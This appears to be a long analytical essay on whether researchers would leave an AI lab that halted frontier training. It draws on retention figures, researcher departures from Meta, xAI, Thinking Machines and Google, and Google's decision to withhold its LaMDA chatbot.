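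AI lab researchers probably have different priorities than these scientists. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred jobs in industry had less taste for academic science than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources. The most important resource for an AI researcher is computing power, and a lab that halted frontier training would stop using it for the largest experiments.

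*The Price of Silence* also separates people who publish because they value open science from people who publish to advance their careers. Sauermann and Roach suggest that the second group may accept lower pay now but later want higher wages or leave. Something similar could be true of people who took a job at a safety-focused lab for less than they could have earned elsewhere. Some did it for safety and others because they thought the lab would become famous and valuable, and it is hard to tell them apart before a halt.

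Google DeepMind is a rough test of what happens when a lab limits publishing. According to the Financial Times, by April 2025 it had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff. For each researcher or advanced engineer who left, DeepMind hired about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 and about two by the third quarter of 2026.

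Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But it also coincided with cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan. Of the people who left in the latest 12 months, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Since OpenAI and Anthropic also disclose little about how they train their best models, a wish to publish cannot explain much of that movement.

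One former engineer gave Nolan a broader explanation, that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". If that is right, a halt could also drive researchers away. DeepMind changed people's jobs gradually, while they still had the computing power to do frontier research, but a halt would change a pretraining lead's job in a day.

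### What retention figures measure

The most quoted figures on staff retention come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate each company's two-year retention rate. Zeki counted hires and departures and estimated how fast each lab's research and engineering staff was growing.

| Company | Two-year retention (SignalFire, May 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki, in Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
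|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64%, for the whole company | 3 in 2025 | No figure |

Anthropic ranks first in every column, which seems to support the idea that a safety mission keeps people. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely in DeepMind's case. It credited Claude's popularity among programmers and Anthropic's culture, which it described as giving staff autonomy and keeping job titles unimportant. SignalFire did not test these explanations against the simpler one, that people wanted shares in a very fast-growing company.

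The retention figures are less precise than they look. People write their own LinkedIn profiles and may leave out dates or update their profiles late. Meta's 64% covers the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list its AI lab separately, so it is almost no evidence about retention among the people who train Meta's models. The groups at the younger labs were also small. If 150 people had joined Anthropic early enough to count, the two-point gap with DeepMind would amount to three people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young for anyone to judge their retention easily.

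Semafor's article drew on another SignalFire study, from August 2025, in which Meta came out "Best in Show" because two engineers had joined for each one who left. Three months earlier, Meta had ranked last of the four in SignalFire's figures on how many recruits stay. The August ratio depends heavily on how many people a company hires.

Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose ten. One doubles in size, so it hires 110 people, or 11 for each departure. The other grows by a quarter, so it hires 35, or 3.5 for each departure. The labs are equally good at keeping staff, but the ratio of hires to departures makes the first look about three times better.

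Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. A lab that starts the year with 100 researchers, grows at Anthropic's rate of 152%, and hires 22 people for each departure would lose about seven people during the year. At OpenAI's growth rate and ratio, it would lose about 21. Anthropic still does better, but its lead shrinks from nearly four to one to about three to one. These estimates are approximate because they combine growth rates averaged over several years with ratios for 2025.

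Part of that lead may come from the share price. An option's fixed price is normally the estimated value of a share when the company grants the option. Anthropic's options have an average fixed price of $2.91, and its shares sold to the public at $83, so the share price has risen more than 28-fold since the typical option was granted. Almost anyone would think twice about leaving in those years, whatever they thought about safety. In the inequality, unvested equity kept growing, so it could keep people at the company with little help from the other terms.

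Rising share values cannot fully explain Anthropic's higher retention, though, because OpenAI's value also rose steeply and it kept fewer of its people. Some of the 13-point gap between the two labs could reflect mission or better management, and some could reflect OpenAI's turmoil in November 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman and took him back within days. Retention at a safety-focused lab whose shares had fallen sharply would be a better test of mission against money, but Anthropic's shares have not fallen that way.

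There is little newer data of the same kind. SignalFire (2026) covers six frontier labs as a group and gives no retention rate for any of them. A SignalFire post from January 2026 repeats the 80% figure for Anthropic and adds that 95% of people offered a job there accept. The 2026 report also found the labs growing more like ordinary large technology companies, with 9.2% of staff in recruiting and human resources. As that continues, company-wide retention rates will become a weaker guide to whether researchers stay.

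### The people who turned Meta down

Some researchers refused enormous offers in the summer of 2025, which is better evidence than survey answers would be. Fortune (2025) cites the investor Deedy Das, who claimed that several had turned down Mark Zuckerberg for jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Das works at Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei said he had refused to match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that Anthropic's staff were staying anyway.

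A refusal shows that the right side of the inequality was larger than the left, but not which term made it larger. Laptop Mag's *Why OpenAI engineers are turning down $100 million from Meta* reports Altman's explanation that staff thought OpenAI had a better chance of building superintelligence and would end up as the more valuable company. The first reason is about the work and the second is about money, and an open-ended halt at OpenAI would undermine both.

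The refusals at Thinking Machines are ambiguous in the same way. TechSpot's *AI engineers reject Meta's $1.5 billion offers* reports that Andrew Tulloch and the colleagues Meta approached all declined. They may have believed in the company, but they also owned part of it, and investors valued it at $12 billion. A co-founder with a 2% stake would have held $240 million on paper, enough to compete with most of Meta's offers even without loyalty.

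Many of the refusals did not last. Altman's statement that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted was at least partly wrong by the end of the same month, according to *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort* (Sternlicht, 2025). Tulloch joined Meta after all. In January 2026, several key employees of Thinking Machines, including co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes their departure as part of a cutthroat struggle for talent.

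By September, Zoph was at Google and Metz was at Meta, according to CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*. Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, left in July 2026, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health. The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI, according to Axios.

The researchers who stayed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 kept doing frontier work while their shares rose in value. They have not yet had to choose between a safety mission and these benefits, which a halt would take away.

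Public statements are not much help in understanding why researchers leave. Fortune (2026) notes that when Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic in June 2026, neither explained the move publicly. Others may be diplomatic in case they want to work with their old colleagues again. Axios reports that top researchers care about pay, computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. An executive recruiter told Axios that the motive was partly money and "some ego about changing the world".

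### Amodei's worry about recruits

In August 2026 Axios reported, citing one unnamed source, that Amodei had expressed concern about new people coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Three weeks later Axios' *Scoop* (2026), also citing an unnamed source, reported that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Neither article includes figures or a direct quotation from Amodei. The reports are still worth taking seriously, because Amodei has a strong incentive to tell the public that Anthropic's staff are there for the mission.

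If Zeki's numbers are right, this worry applies to most of the technical staff. A team that grows by 152% in a year goes from 100 people to 252, so at least 60% of them have been there for less than a year. After two such years, at most 16% have been there for more than two. SignalFire's 80% is for people who had joined Anthropic by about early 2023, when it was a small and risky startup with an unusual interest in safety. There is no good reason to assume that people who joined in 2026, when it was about to go public, have the same motives.

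Anthropic has asked some job applicants about putting safety ahead of money. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer asked how they would react if Anthropic gave up on AI for the sake of safety and its shares became worthless. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, and some applicants remember a milder version about safety and revenue. Two other former employees said the question was not always asked. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that candidates were being asked it in 2025.

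The question comes close to describing an open-ended halt in its harshest form. With $40 million on offer elsewhere and shares worth nothing, the example researcher would have to value the non-financial reasons to stay at $40 million. One Blind user said they told the interviewer they would not be happy, and thought the answer was received badly.

The answers probably reveal little, because an applicant can guess the right one. Axios cites Bloomberg's reporting that some candidates spend thousands of dollars on private coaching or mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies. The founder of one coaching firm said the expense makes sense if the coaching raises a salary by $200,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* reports a developer's remark that nobody can really test conviction while pay is this high. The question could still put off a few people who would hate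 to work at a lab that might give up its fortune, and anyone Anthropic hires will find it harder to claim later that nobody warned them.

Many Anthropic employees will be free to sell much of their stock from 2027, and what they do then should be better evidence of their motives than their interviews were. If a large number sell and quit, Amodei's worry will look justified. If most stay, money will be a weaker explanation, but that would not prove they are there for safety, since they might just enjoy training the most powerful models in the world.

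## Do researchers leave labs that fall behind?

Researchers often say they want to work on the strongest models, and a lab that halted for long enough would no longer have them. Several labs lost ground between 2023 and 2026 while trying hard to keep up, and each of them lost well-known researchers. But some of those labs were also badly run or short of computing power, and rich rivals were bidding for their staff throughout, so it is hard to tell how many people would have left if falling behind had been the only problem.

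Losses are easier to compare using fixed lists of names than total headcount. Each row below starts with such a list and gives the number of people who had left by a later date. The last column gives the yearly rate of loss. For example, if 16 of 29 people remain after about five years, the group has lost around 11% of its remaining members each year, because 0.89⁵ is roughly 16/29.

| Group | Left | Period | Loss per year |
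|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of Meta's first Llama paper | 11 of 14 | February 2023 to May 2025 | 50% |
| xAI's co-founders, apart from Elon Musk | 11 of 11 | July 2023 to April 2026 | All gone in under three years |
| Founding staff of Thinking Machines Lab | 13 of 42 | February 2025 to July 2026 | 23% |
| OpenAI's co-founders | 8 of 11 | December 2015 to August 2024 | 14% |
| Authors of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper | 13 of 29 | July 2021 to August 2026 | 11% |

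Business Insider counted the Llama authors, and TensorFeed, a small AI news site, is the source for xAI. The Thinking Machines figure comes from Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), and the AlphaFold figure from Zeki Data.

In the last two rows, OpenAI led the field for the final years covered, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, was far better than any competing system when it appeared. So even leading teams seem to lose 11% to 14% of their most sought-after people each year. These groups are tiny, though, and journalists tend to count departures from them when people are already leaving, so the rates are probably higher than those for ordinary researchers.

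### Meta lost the Llama team before Llama failed

By May 2025, a month after Llama 4's poor reception, only three of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper still worked at Meta. Most of the other 11 had left in 2023, when Llama was the model family that outside developers were most eager to build on, so their departures are not evidence that researchers leave labs that fall behind. Five of them went to Mistral, a French company that did not yet have a model. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix co-founded it that spring, and the other three joined them there.

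The most prominent researcher to leave Meta around the time of Llama 4 was Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research group. She announced her departure on April 1, 2025, four days before the model came out, so the public reaction cannot have caused it, though people inside Meta may already have known that the model was weak.

Meta then hired dozens of researchers for its superintelligence lab, and a few left almost at once. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves*, a list that software compiled from news reports, shows Avi Verma, Ethan Knight and Chaya Nayak moving from Meta to OpenAI in August 2025. According to WIRED, Verma and Knight had both worked at OpenAI before and stayed at Meta for less than a month. Nayak had been at Meta for almost a decade.

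Verma and Knight knew when they joined Meta in July 2025 that its models trailed OpenAI's, and that did not change in the next few weeks. They presumably returned to OpenAI because they disliked something else about working at Meta or preferred what OpenAI offered them. Meta's reorganization of the new lab in August may also have contributed.

### Founders who left xAI and Thinking Machines

Three of xAI's 11 co-founders had left by the end of 2025. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI, Christian Szegedy went to another startup, and Igor Babuschkin started an investment firm with an interest in AI safety. The other eight left in the first few months of 2026. One of them, Ross Nordeen, went to Anthropic, according to Xinzhiyuan's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

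xAI had one of the largest chip clusters in the world, so a shortage of computing power is an unlikely explanation. The company was in turmoil when most of the founders left. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had taken it over in February, and Musk said that xAI had not been built properly the first time and was starting again. xAI did trail OpenAI and Anthropic. But by August 2026 its models ranked above Google's on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Google was still hiring more researchers than it lost, while xAI had lost every founder but Musk. Management seems a better explanation for that difference than rank.

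Thinking Machines was behind from the start, because it did not release a model of its own until July 2026. In January 2026, Mira Murati announced at a staff meeting that she had fired a co-founder, Barret Zoph. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that he was fired for poor performance and talking to competitors. Co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz resigned over Slack during the meeting. Five people left that week, and four of them joined OpenAI.

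Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the hires had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Thinking Machines was also planning to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion, about four times its previous one. Those who left either doubted this would happen or wanted to leave badly enough to give up a strong financial reason to wait.

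Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in July, a few days after it released its first model, Inkling, and just as it was starting to catch up. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her farewell note, in which she wrote that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than ever before. OpenAI confirmed a day later that she was coming back to work on using AI to build better AI. Huxiu interprets the note as a wish to escape a co-founder's endless responsibilities, since she evidently still wanted to do research.

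After that, only two of the six co-founders remained, but 29 of the 42 founding staff did. This fits the idea that people with the best outside options leave first. Still, most of the founding team stayed for nearly a year and a half, even though the company was behind and short of leaders, and Meta and OpenAI kept hiring away its staff.

### Google's losses in the summer of 2026

Google's case is more informative, because Google held the lead and then lost it within months. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency in response. Google then fell behind in coding and in agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In May 2026 it promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but the model was still unreleased in August. Well-known people left in quick succession:

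- On June 17, Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, announced a move to OpenAI. Shazeer had already left Google once, in 2021, and Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) points out that this second exit came less than two years after the Character.AI deal that brought Shazeer back.
- On June 19, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic.
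- On June 24, Bloomberg reported that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, would follow Jumper to Anthropic.
- On August 5, Google announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with three other senior researchers to found a startup. On the same day, Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind.

Adler and Pritzel's departures from Google are probably the best evidence that researchers left because their lab fell behind. The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) notes that Adler worked on AI coding, where Google lagged most, and Pritzel on pretraining. They moved to Anthropic, which had the most successful coding tools. But they were also following a close colleague, and Anthropic was about to go public.

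Dean seems to have left for different reasons. The Week's *Google* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that venture funding and the chance to run a company lured him away. He left on good terms, and Google invested in his startup, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Google's investment makes it less likely that he left because he had given up on its research.

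Jumper had led a team that was ahead of its competitors, so Gemini's troubles are not an obvious reason to leave. In July the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold 2 paper's authors to other projects, including Gemini, over the previous year. For some of them, the change in their work may have mattered more than Google's rank. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 authors have left over five years, about what DeepMind's two-year retention rate of 78% would predict. Nolan describes these as heavy losses, but the total alone is not evidence of an exodus.

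Frustration at being behind was only one of the reasons DeepMind staff gave Nolan. They also cited rivals' cash and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Google's shares, which were already public, were much less likely to multiply in value, though Google did pay some staff large retention and equity bonuses. Researchers also resented Google for selling scarce computing capacity to other labs, including Anthropic, while their own projects went short, according to CNBC reporting cited by Tech Brew. Analysts at SemiAnalysis blame a slow, timid bureaucracy that they think no change of leaders will fix.

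One DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the team felt it had to catch up. Overwork like this is one way falling behind can itself cause departures, and a halted lab might largely avoid it. Its researchers would know their models were getting older, but nobody would ask them to work weekends to overtake OpenAI.

Google's losses also suggest that one departure can prompt others. Adler and Pritzel followed Jumper within days, and Dean left with three colleagues. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) attributes such follow-on departures to famous researchers recruiting people they know. Alphabet's shares fell by 5% to 6% on June 22, which market reports cited by Search Engine Journal blamed on worries about both AI spending and Google's ability to keep senior researchers. A fall like that gives remaining employees slightly less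 reason to stay for their unvested shares.

### Where DeepMind's researchers went

Individual cases can mislead, so larger samples are useful. For figures compiled in August 2026, Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. It shared the results exclusively with Fortune. The data may miss people who publish little about their jobs.

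Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's models were worse than Google's for at least part of that year, which suggests that these people didn't leave mainly to work on the best models. The other 40% went elsewhere, and some founded companies, which start out further from the frontier than Google. *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni* (Chandler, 2026) cites data from the firm Evertrace showing that 112 former DeepMind employees launched startups in about a year.

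In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but three years later it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki says Anthropic and Mistral gained the most. Anthropic had better models than Google for much of that period. Mistral did not, but it let people work on large models in Paris, which mattered more to some of them than being at the frontier.

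Zeki also found what Nolan calls a net loss in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. People with that expertise made up 19.2% of those who left but only 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left, though, so it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. The new specialists may not make up for the loss of experienced ones, especially if one of those who left is Shazeer.

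The same ratio of hires to departures suggests that a lab's rank isn't the only factor. It was about six times as high in the second quarter of 2023, when Google was also clearly behind and panicking over ChatGPT. Some of the difference may be an artifact, because Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind in April 2023 and those transfers could look like hires in public profiles. Only the two endpoints are public, so it is unclear whether the ratio improved when Gemini 3 took the lead.

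### Labs that trailed and kept their people

Anthropic is the clearest counterexample. It released the first version of Claude in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, and trailed OpenAI for at least another year. Yet it kept its early recruits better than the other labs in SignalFire's figures. Those recruits had shares in a fast-growing company and presumably expected it to catch up, as it did.

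Meta attracted people from better labs while it was behind. A second scan, Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market*, found 68 moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Meta gained 29 people and lost 18. The other Keenable scan covers almost the same period and found only 21 moves, so neither total is reliable. But in both, more people went from OpenAI to Meta than the other way. Tencent's hiring from ByteDance fits the same pattern.

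Google also won researchers back while it was trailing. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it brought back Shazeer and several others through its deal with Character.AI. Google got less than two years of Shazeer's work for its money, but he was Gemini's technical co-lead, and Google took the lead during that time, at least briefly.

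These labs paid a lot for people, and they could also tell recruits that they would soon be competitive again. That mattered because researchers care about where a lab is heading as well as where it stands. Someone who joined Meta in July 2025 could see its chips and budget and reasonably expect better models within a year.

### Falling behind by choice

Every lab that fell behind and lost people was also poorly run, short of chips or unable to match rivals' offers, so no case isolates the effect of falling behind. In the table, teams that led their fields lost 11% to 14% of their stars each year. Thinking Machines lost 23% of its founding staff each year, though some of that must be due to poor management and rivals' money. As a rough guess, a lab whose only problem was falling behind would probably lose its best people at a rate between these two.

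At 11% to 14% a year, a lab with 20 pretraining leads would lose four or five of them in two years even without falling behind. At 23%, it would lose about eight. So falling behind might lead to up to four extra departures over two years, which is serious, but most of the leads would stay.

A unilateral halt could drive away more researchers than falling behind did at Meta and Google, because neither company told its staff to stop trying to catch up. Many people probably stayed at labs that were behind because they expected the next year's models to be competitive. A pretraining lead at a lab that had halted with no restart date would have no reason to expect that, but during a pause of a few months, most staff still could.

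## Did Google's caution over LaMDA drive its researchers out?

None of those labs fell behind on purpose, but Google came closer to doing so in 2020 and 2021, when it had one of the best chatbots in the world and would not let the public use it. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had pushed hardest for its release, resigned and founded Character.AI. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google had to rush to release a rival.

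The case looks like a warning to any lab considering holding back for safety, but its relevance depends on why these researchers left and whether blocking a product is comparable to stopping training.

### A chatbot that Google would not release

De Freitas began the chatbot as a side project while working as an engineer at YouTube. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as Meena. (Adiwardana is De Freitas, who has published under both surnames.) Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the team trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

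To compare Meena with other chatbots, the team asked people to chat with each one and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know" often makes sense but is rarely specific. The average of the percentages of replies that met each standard was 79% for Meena, 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for the best of the other chatbots. The score did not measure whether replies were offensive, and the team used a separate filter to remove toxic ones during the tests.

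Google published the paper but did not release the model. In the accompanying blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) explained that Google would not offer an outside demo for now because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. They said Google might share the trained model with researchers within months, but it never did.

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reproduces the fullest account of what happened inside the company, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report. The team behind the chatbot Meena had asked for at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, told the Journal that Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those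 principles in 2018, after employees protested its work on a military drone project. Some staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

Shazeer then joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA and gave it far more data and computing power. Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to let outside researchers use LaMDA, to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but executives would not approve a demo. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed a conference audience two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane.

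When the pair prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated their company that November.

The Journal's account of their motives relies mostly on unnamed people, because both men declined to be interviewed. Shazeer's public explanation was milder. He said "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He has also described the refusal as a large company weighing what it could lose against what it could gain. That fits the accounts of current and former employees in the Journal, who said executives feared that a public demo could damage Google's reputation and its search advertising business. So safety was probably a real reason for the refusals, but not the only one.

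### Did the caution have grounds?

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reported the chatbot's test results a few months after De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had left Google. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and was trained on nearly 40 times as many words.

The results are a good argument for the cautious side, because making the model bigger improved its conversation but hardly made it safer. A model that has only learned to predict text will imitate the unsafe parts of that text. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small amount of chosen data, helped much more. The team paid crowdworkers to chat with LaMDA, sometimes while trying to provoke it, and to label replies that broke a list of safety rules based on Google's principles. LaMDA learned to predict those labels. It then drafted several replies to each message, threw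 out the ones it rated unsafe, and sent the best of the rest.

The team also taught LaMDA to check its claims with a search tool before answering. Even so, known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world. When LaMDA played Mount Everest in a test of its use in education, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the raters could not trace to a known source. As a music recommender, it gave a broken link about 7% of the time. It still scored well below the crowdworkers on both safety and factual support.

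Thoppilan and colleagues also warned that most of LaMDA's testers found its common faults but missed the rare ones, which could be worse. They called LaMDA a recipe for eventually making versions fit for products.

All these figures describe LaMDA after fine-tuning. The versions that De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to release in 2020 and 2021 were presumably worse, so Google had decent grounds for keeping them out of an assistant with half a billion users. It had weaker grounds for refusing access to outside researchers, who could have found more of the rare faults. A few hundred academics were also unlikely to be misled by a chatbot playing a character.

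Events after ChatGPT's release support both sides of the argument. When Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported disturbing conversations within weeks, and Microsoft limited the length of chats. Google's preview of its chatbot, Bard, contained factual errors. But ChatGPT was enormously popular despite similar faults. Google told the Journal that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. Its models had improved by then, but it had probably also lowered its standard for release, and competition seems to be the main reason.

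Some people who wanted Google to be cautious were also dissatisfied. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who had co-led its AI ethics team, said that Google had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of large language models and then complaining about it in an email. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. More than 2,200 Google employees signed an open letter protesting her treatment, according to Fortune (2020), though signing a letter is much easier than resigning. Within about a year, Google lost both its best-known critic of large language models and two of the people keenest to release one.

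### The other Transformer authors

The story that Google's caution drove its researchers out has grown because of an earlier group who also left. In 2017 eight Google researchers, including Shazeer, wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other modern language model. By July 2023 all eight had left Google. DeepMind did much better at keeping its AlphaFold 2 researchers, 16 of whom were still there after five years.

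Most of the eight have explained themselves in public. Seven of them spoke to the Financial Times, in an article that Today in the Markets' *Transformers* reproduces, and two spoke to a Bloomberg columnist for a piece that Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished. The reason given for Llion Jones, the last to leave, comes from a Korean newsletter, betaai, in *Attention Is All You Need 저자는 어디로 갔을까?*

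| Author | Left | Went on to | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | Near, now a blockchain company | Google would act only on billion-dollar ideas |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Cohere, which sells language models to businesses | Google's products were not adopting the technology |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | OpenAI | None reported |
| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI | A new kind of software seemed easier to build elsewhere |
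| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Adept, then Essential AI | Google put its existing products first and moved slowly |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Inceptive, which designs molecules for medicine | Wanted to apply the technology to biology |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Character.AI | Launching products is difficult at a large company |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Sakana AI, a research lab in Tokyo | Google's size and bureaucracy limited his research |

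Shazeer is the only one of the eight whose departure anyone has tied to a release that Google blocked on safety grounds. He is also the only one who co-wrote the LaMDA paper. Polosukhin left before Meena existed, and Jones left after Google had released Bard, so Google's earlier refusals to release its chatbots can't explain either departure.

Gomez, Vaswani and Parmar are harder to classify. Like Shazeer, they complained that Google was slow to turn the technology into products, but none of the three blamed safety reviews. Gomez was disappointed that the products he used weren't changing. Vaswani wanted to build computers that people could talk to, so Google's caution about chatbots might have put him off, but he blamed the company's structure. All three might well have left even if Google had had no AI principles.

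None of the eight named money as a reason for leaving. People rarely do, and founders have a particular reason not to, since "Google was too slow" helps them explain to customers and investors why their startup should exist. Advisor Perspectives put the combined value of the authors' companies at about $4.1 billion in July 2023. Five of the eight left in 2021, when the argument over LaMDA came to a head and venture capital had a record year. Anyone with the Transformer paper on their CV could have raised money that year.

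Google's caution probably drove out two important people, De Freitas and Shazeer, and may have helped push out two or three more, but most of the team stayed at first. The LaMDA paper lists about 60 authors and marks only De Freitas and Shazeer as having left Google by the time it came out. More may have left later.

### What the $2.7 billion bought

Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI brought Shazeer and De Freitas back in 2024. People at Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by OODA Loop. Google co-founder Sergey Brin helped arrange the deal. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* relays Brin's remark that the company had been too timid about releasing AI applications.

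The $2.7 billion may not be a good measure of what Google's caution cost it. Kruppa and Thomas (2024), in *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit*, reported that the deal had started a debate over whether large technology companies were overspending on AI. Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor, asked whether Shazeer was really "20 times as good as other people".

But Shazeer did not receive most of the money. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. That price implies a value of about $2.5 billion, so buying out the shareholders accounts for nearly all of the payment. Shazeer, one of those shareholders, made hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Futurism. That is roughly what Meta offered its most expensive recruits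 a year later.

Before the deal, Huang wrote in The Information that the startup's head start had shrunk as bigger rivals moved into chatbots. Google still paid well above the startup's last valuation, which suggests that it mostly wanted the people.

The $2.7 billion probably understates what caution cost Google. It leaves out nearly three years of Shazeer's work and whatever Google lost by letting OpenAI reach the public first. The figure could also be too high, because Shazeer might have left in 2021 anyway and an early release would have had its own costs. The sum is less than four days of Alphabet's 2022 revenue, but a limited public demo might have kept both men in 2021 and would surely have been cheaper.

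The pair's return also suggests that such departures can be reversed. By 2024 Google was releasing chatbots quickly, so their main complaint no longer applied. A lab that ended its halt might win some people back, though it would have to pay for them and might lose them again, as Google lost Shazeer in 2026.

### How much a halt would resemble this

Google never stopped the research. After refusing to release Meena, it let the same team train a model 50 times larger, using 1,024 of Google's specialized AI chips for almost 58 days. De Freitas and Shazeer lacked users, but they could still train large models, which a pretraining lead could not do under a halt.

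A halted lab would be in the opposite position, because it could still release and improve products based on its existing models. Someone who mainly wanted to release a chatbot to millions of people might be happier there than at Google in 2021, at least until the models began to seem outdated, but someone who mainly wanted to train bigger models would be worse off. Shazeer seems to have wanted both, so he would be unlikely to stay at either.

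Google's size also makes the case hard to generalize. It had about 7,100 people working on AI in a workforce of about 140,000, according to an estimate in an Advisor Perspectives column, while OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers. Several former Google scientists said they needed approval from several layers of management around the time of the Transformer. The columnist concluded that "slow doesn't always mean cautious". Google repeatedly refused De Freitas and Shazeer's requests, for varying reasons. A lab that announced a halt would instead be making one large public decision, and its staff could at least argue with the reasons.

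Staff might also agree with the reasons for a halt. Google was worried about bias, offensive replies and invented facts, and De Freitas and Shazeer evidently thought these risks were worth taking for a technology they expected to transform search. Researchers who feared that the next model could help kill large numbers of people would presumably be more willing to hold it back.

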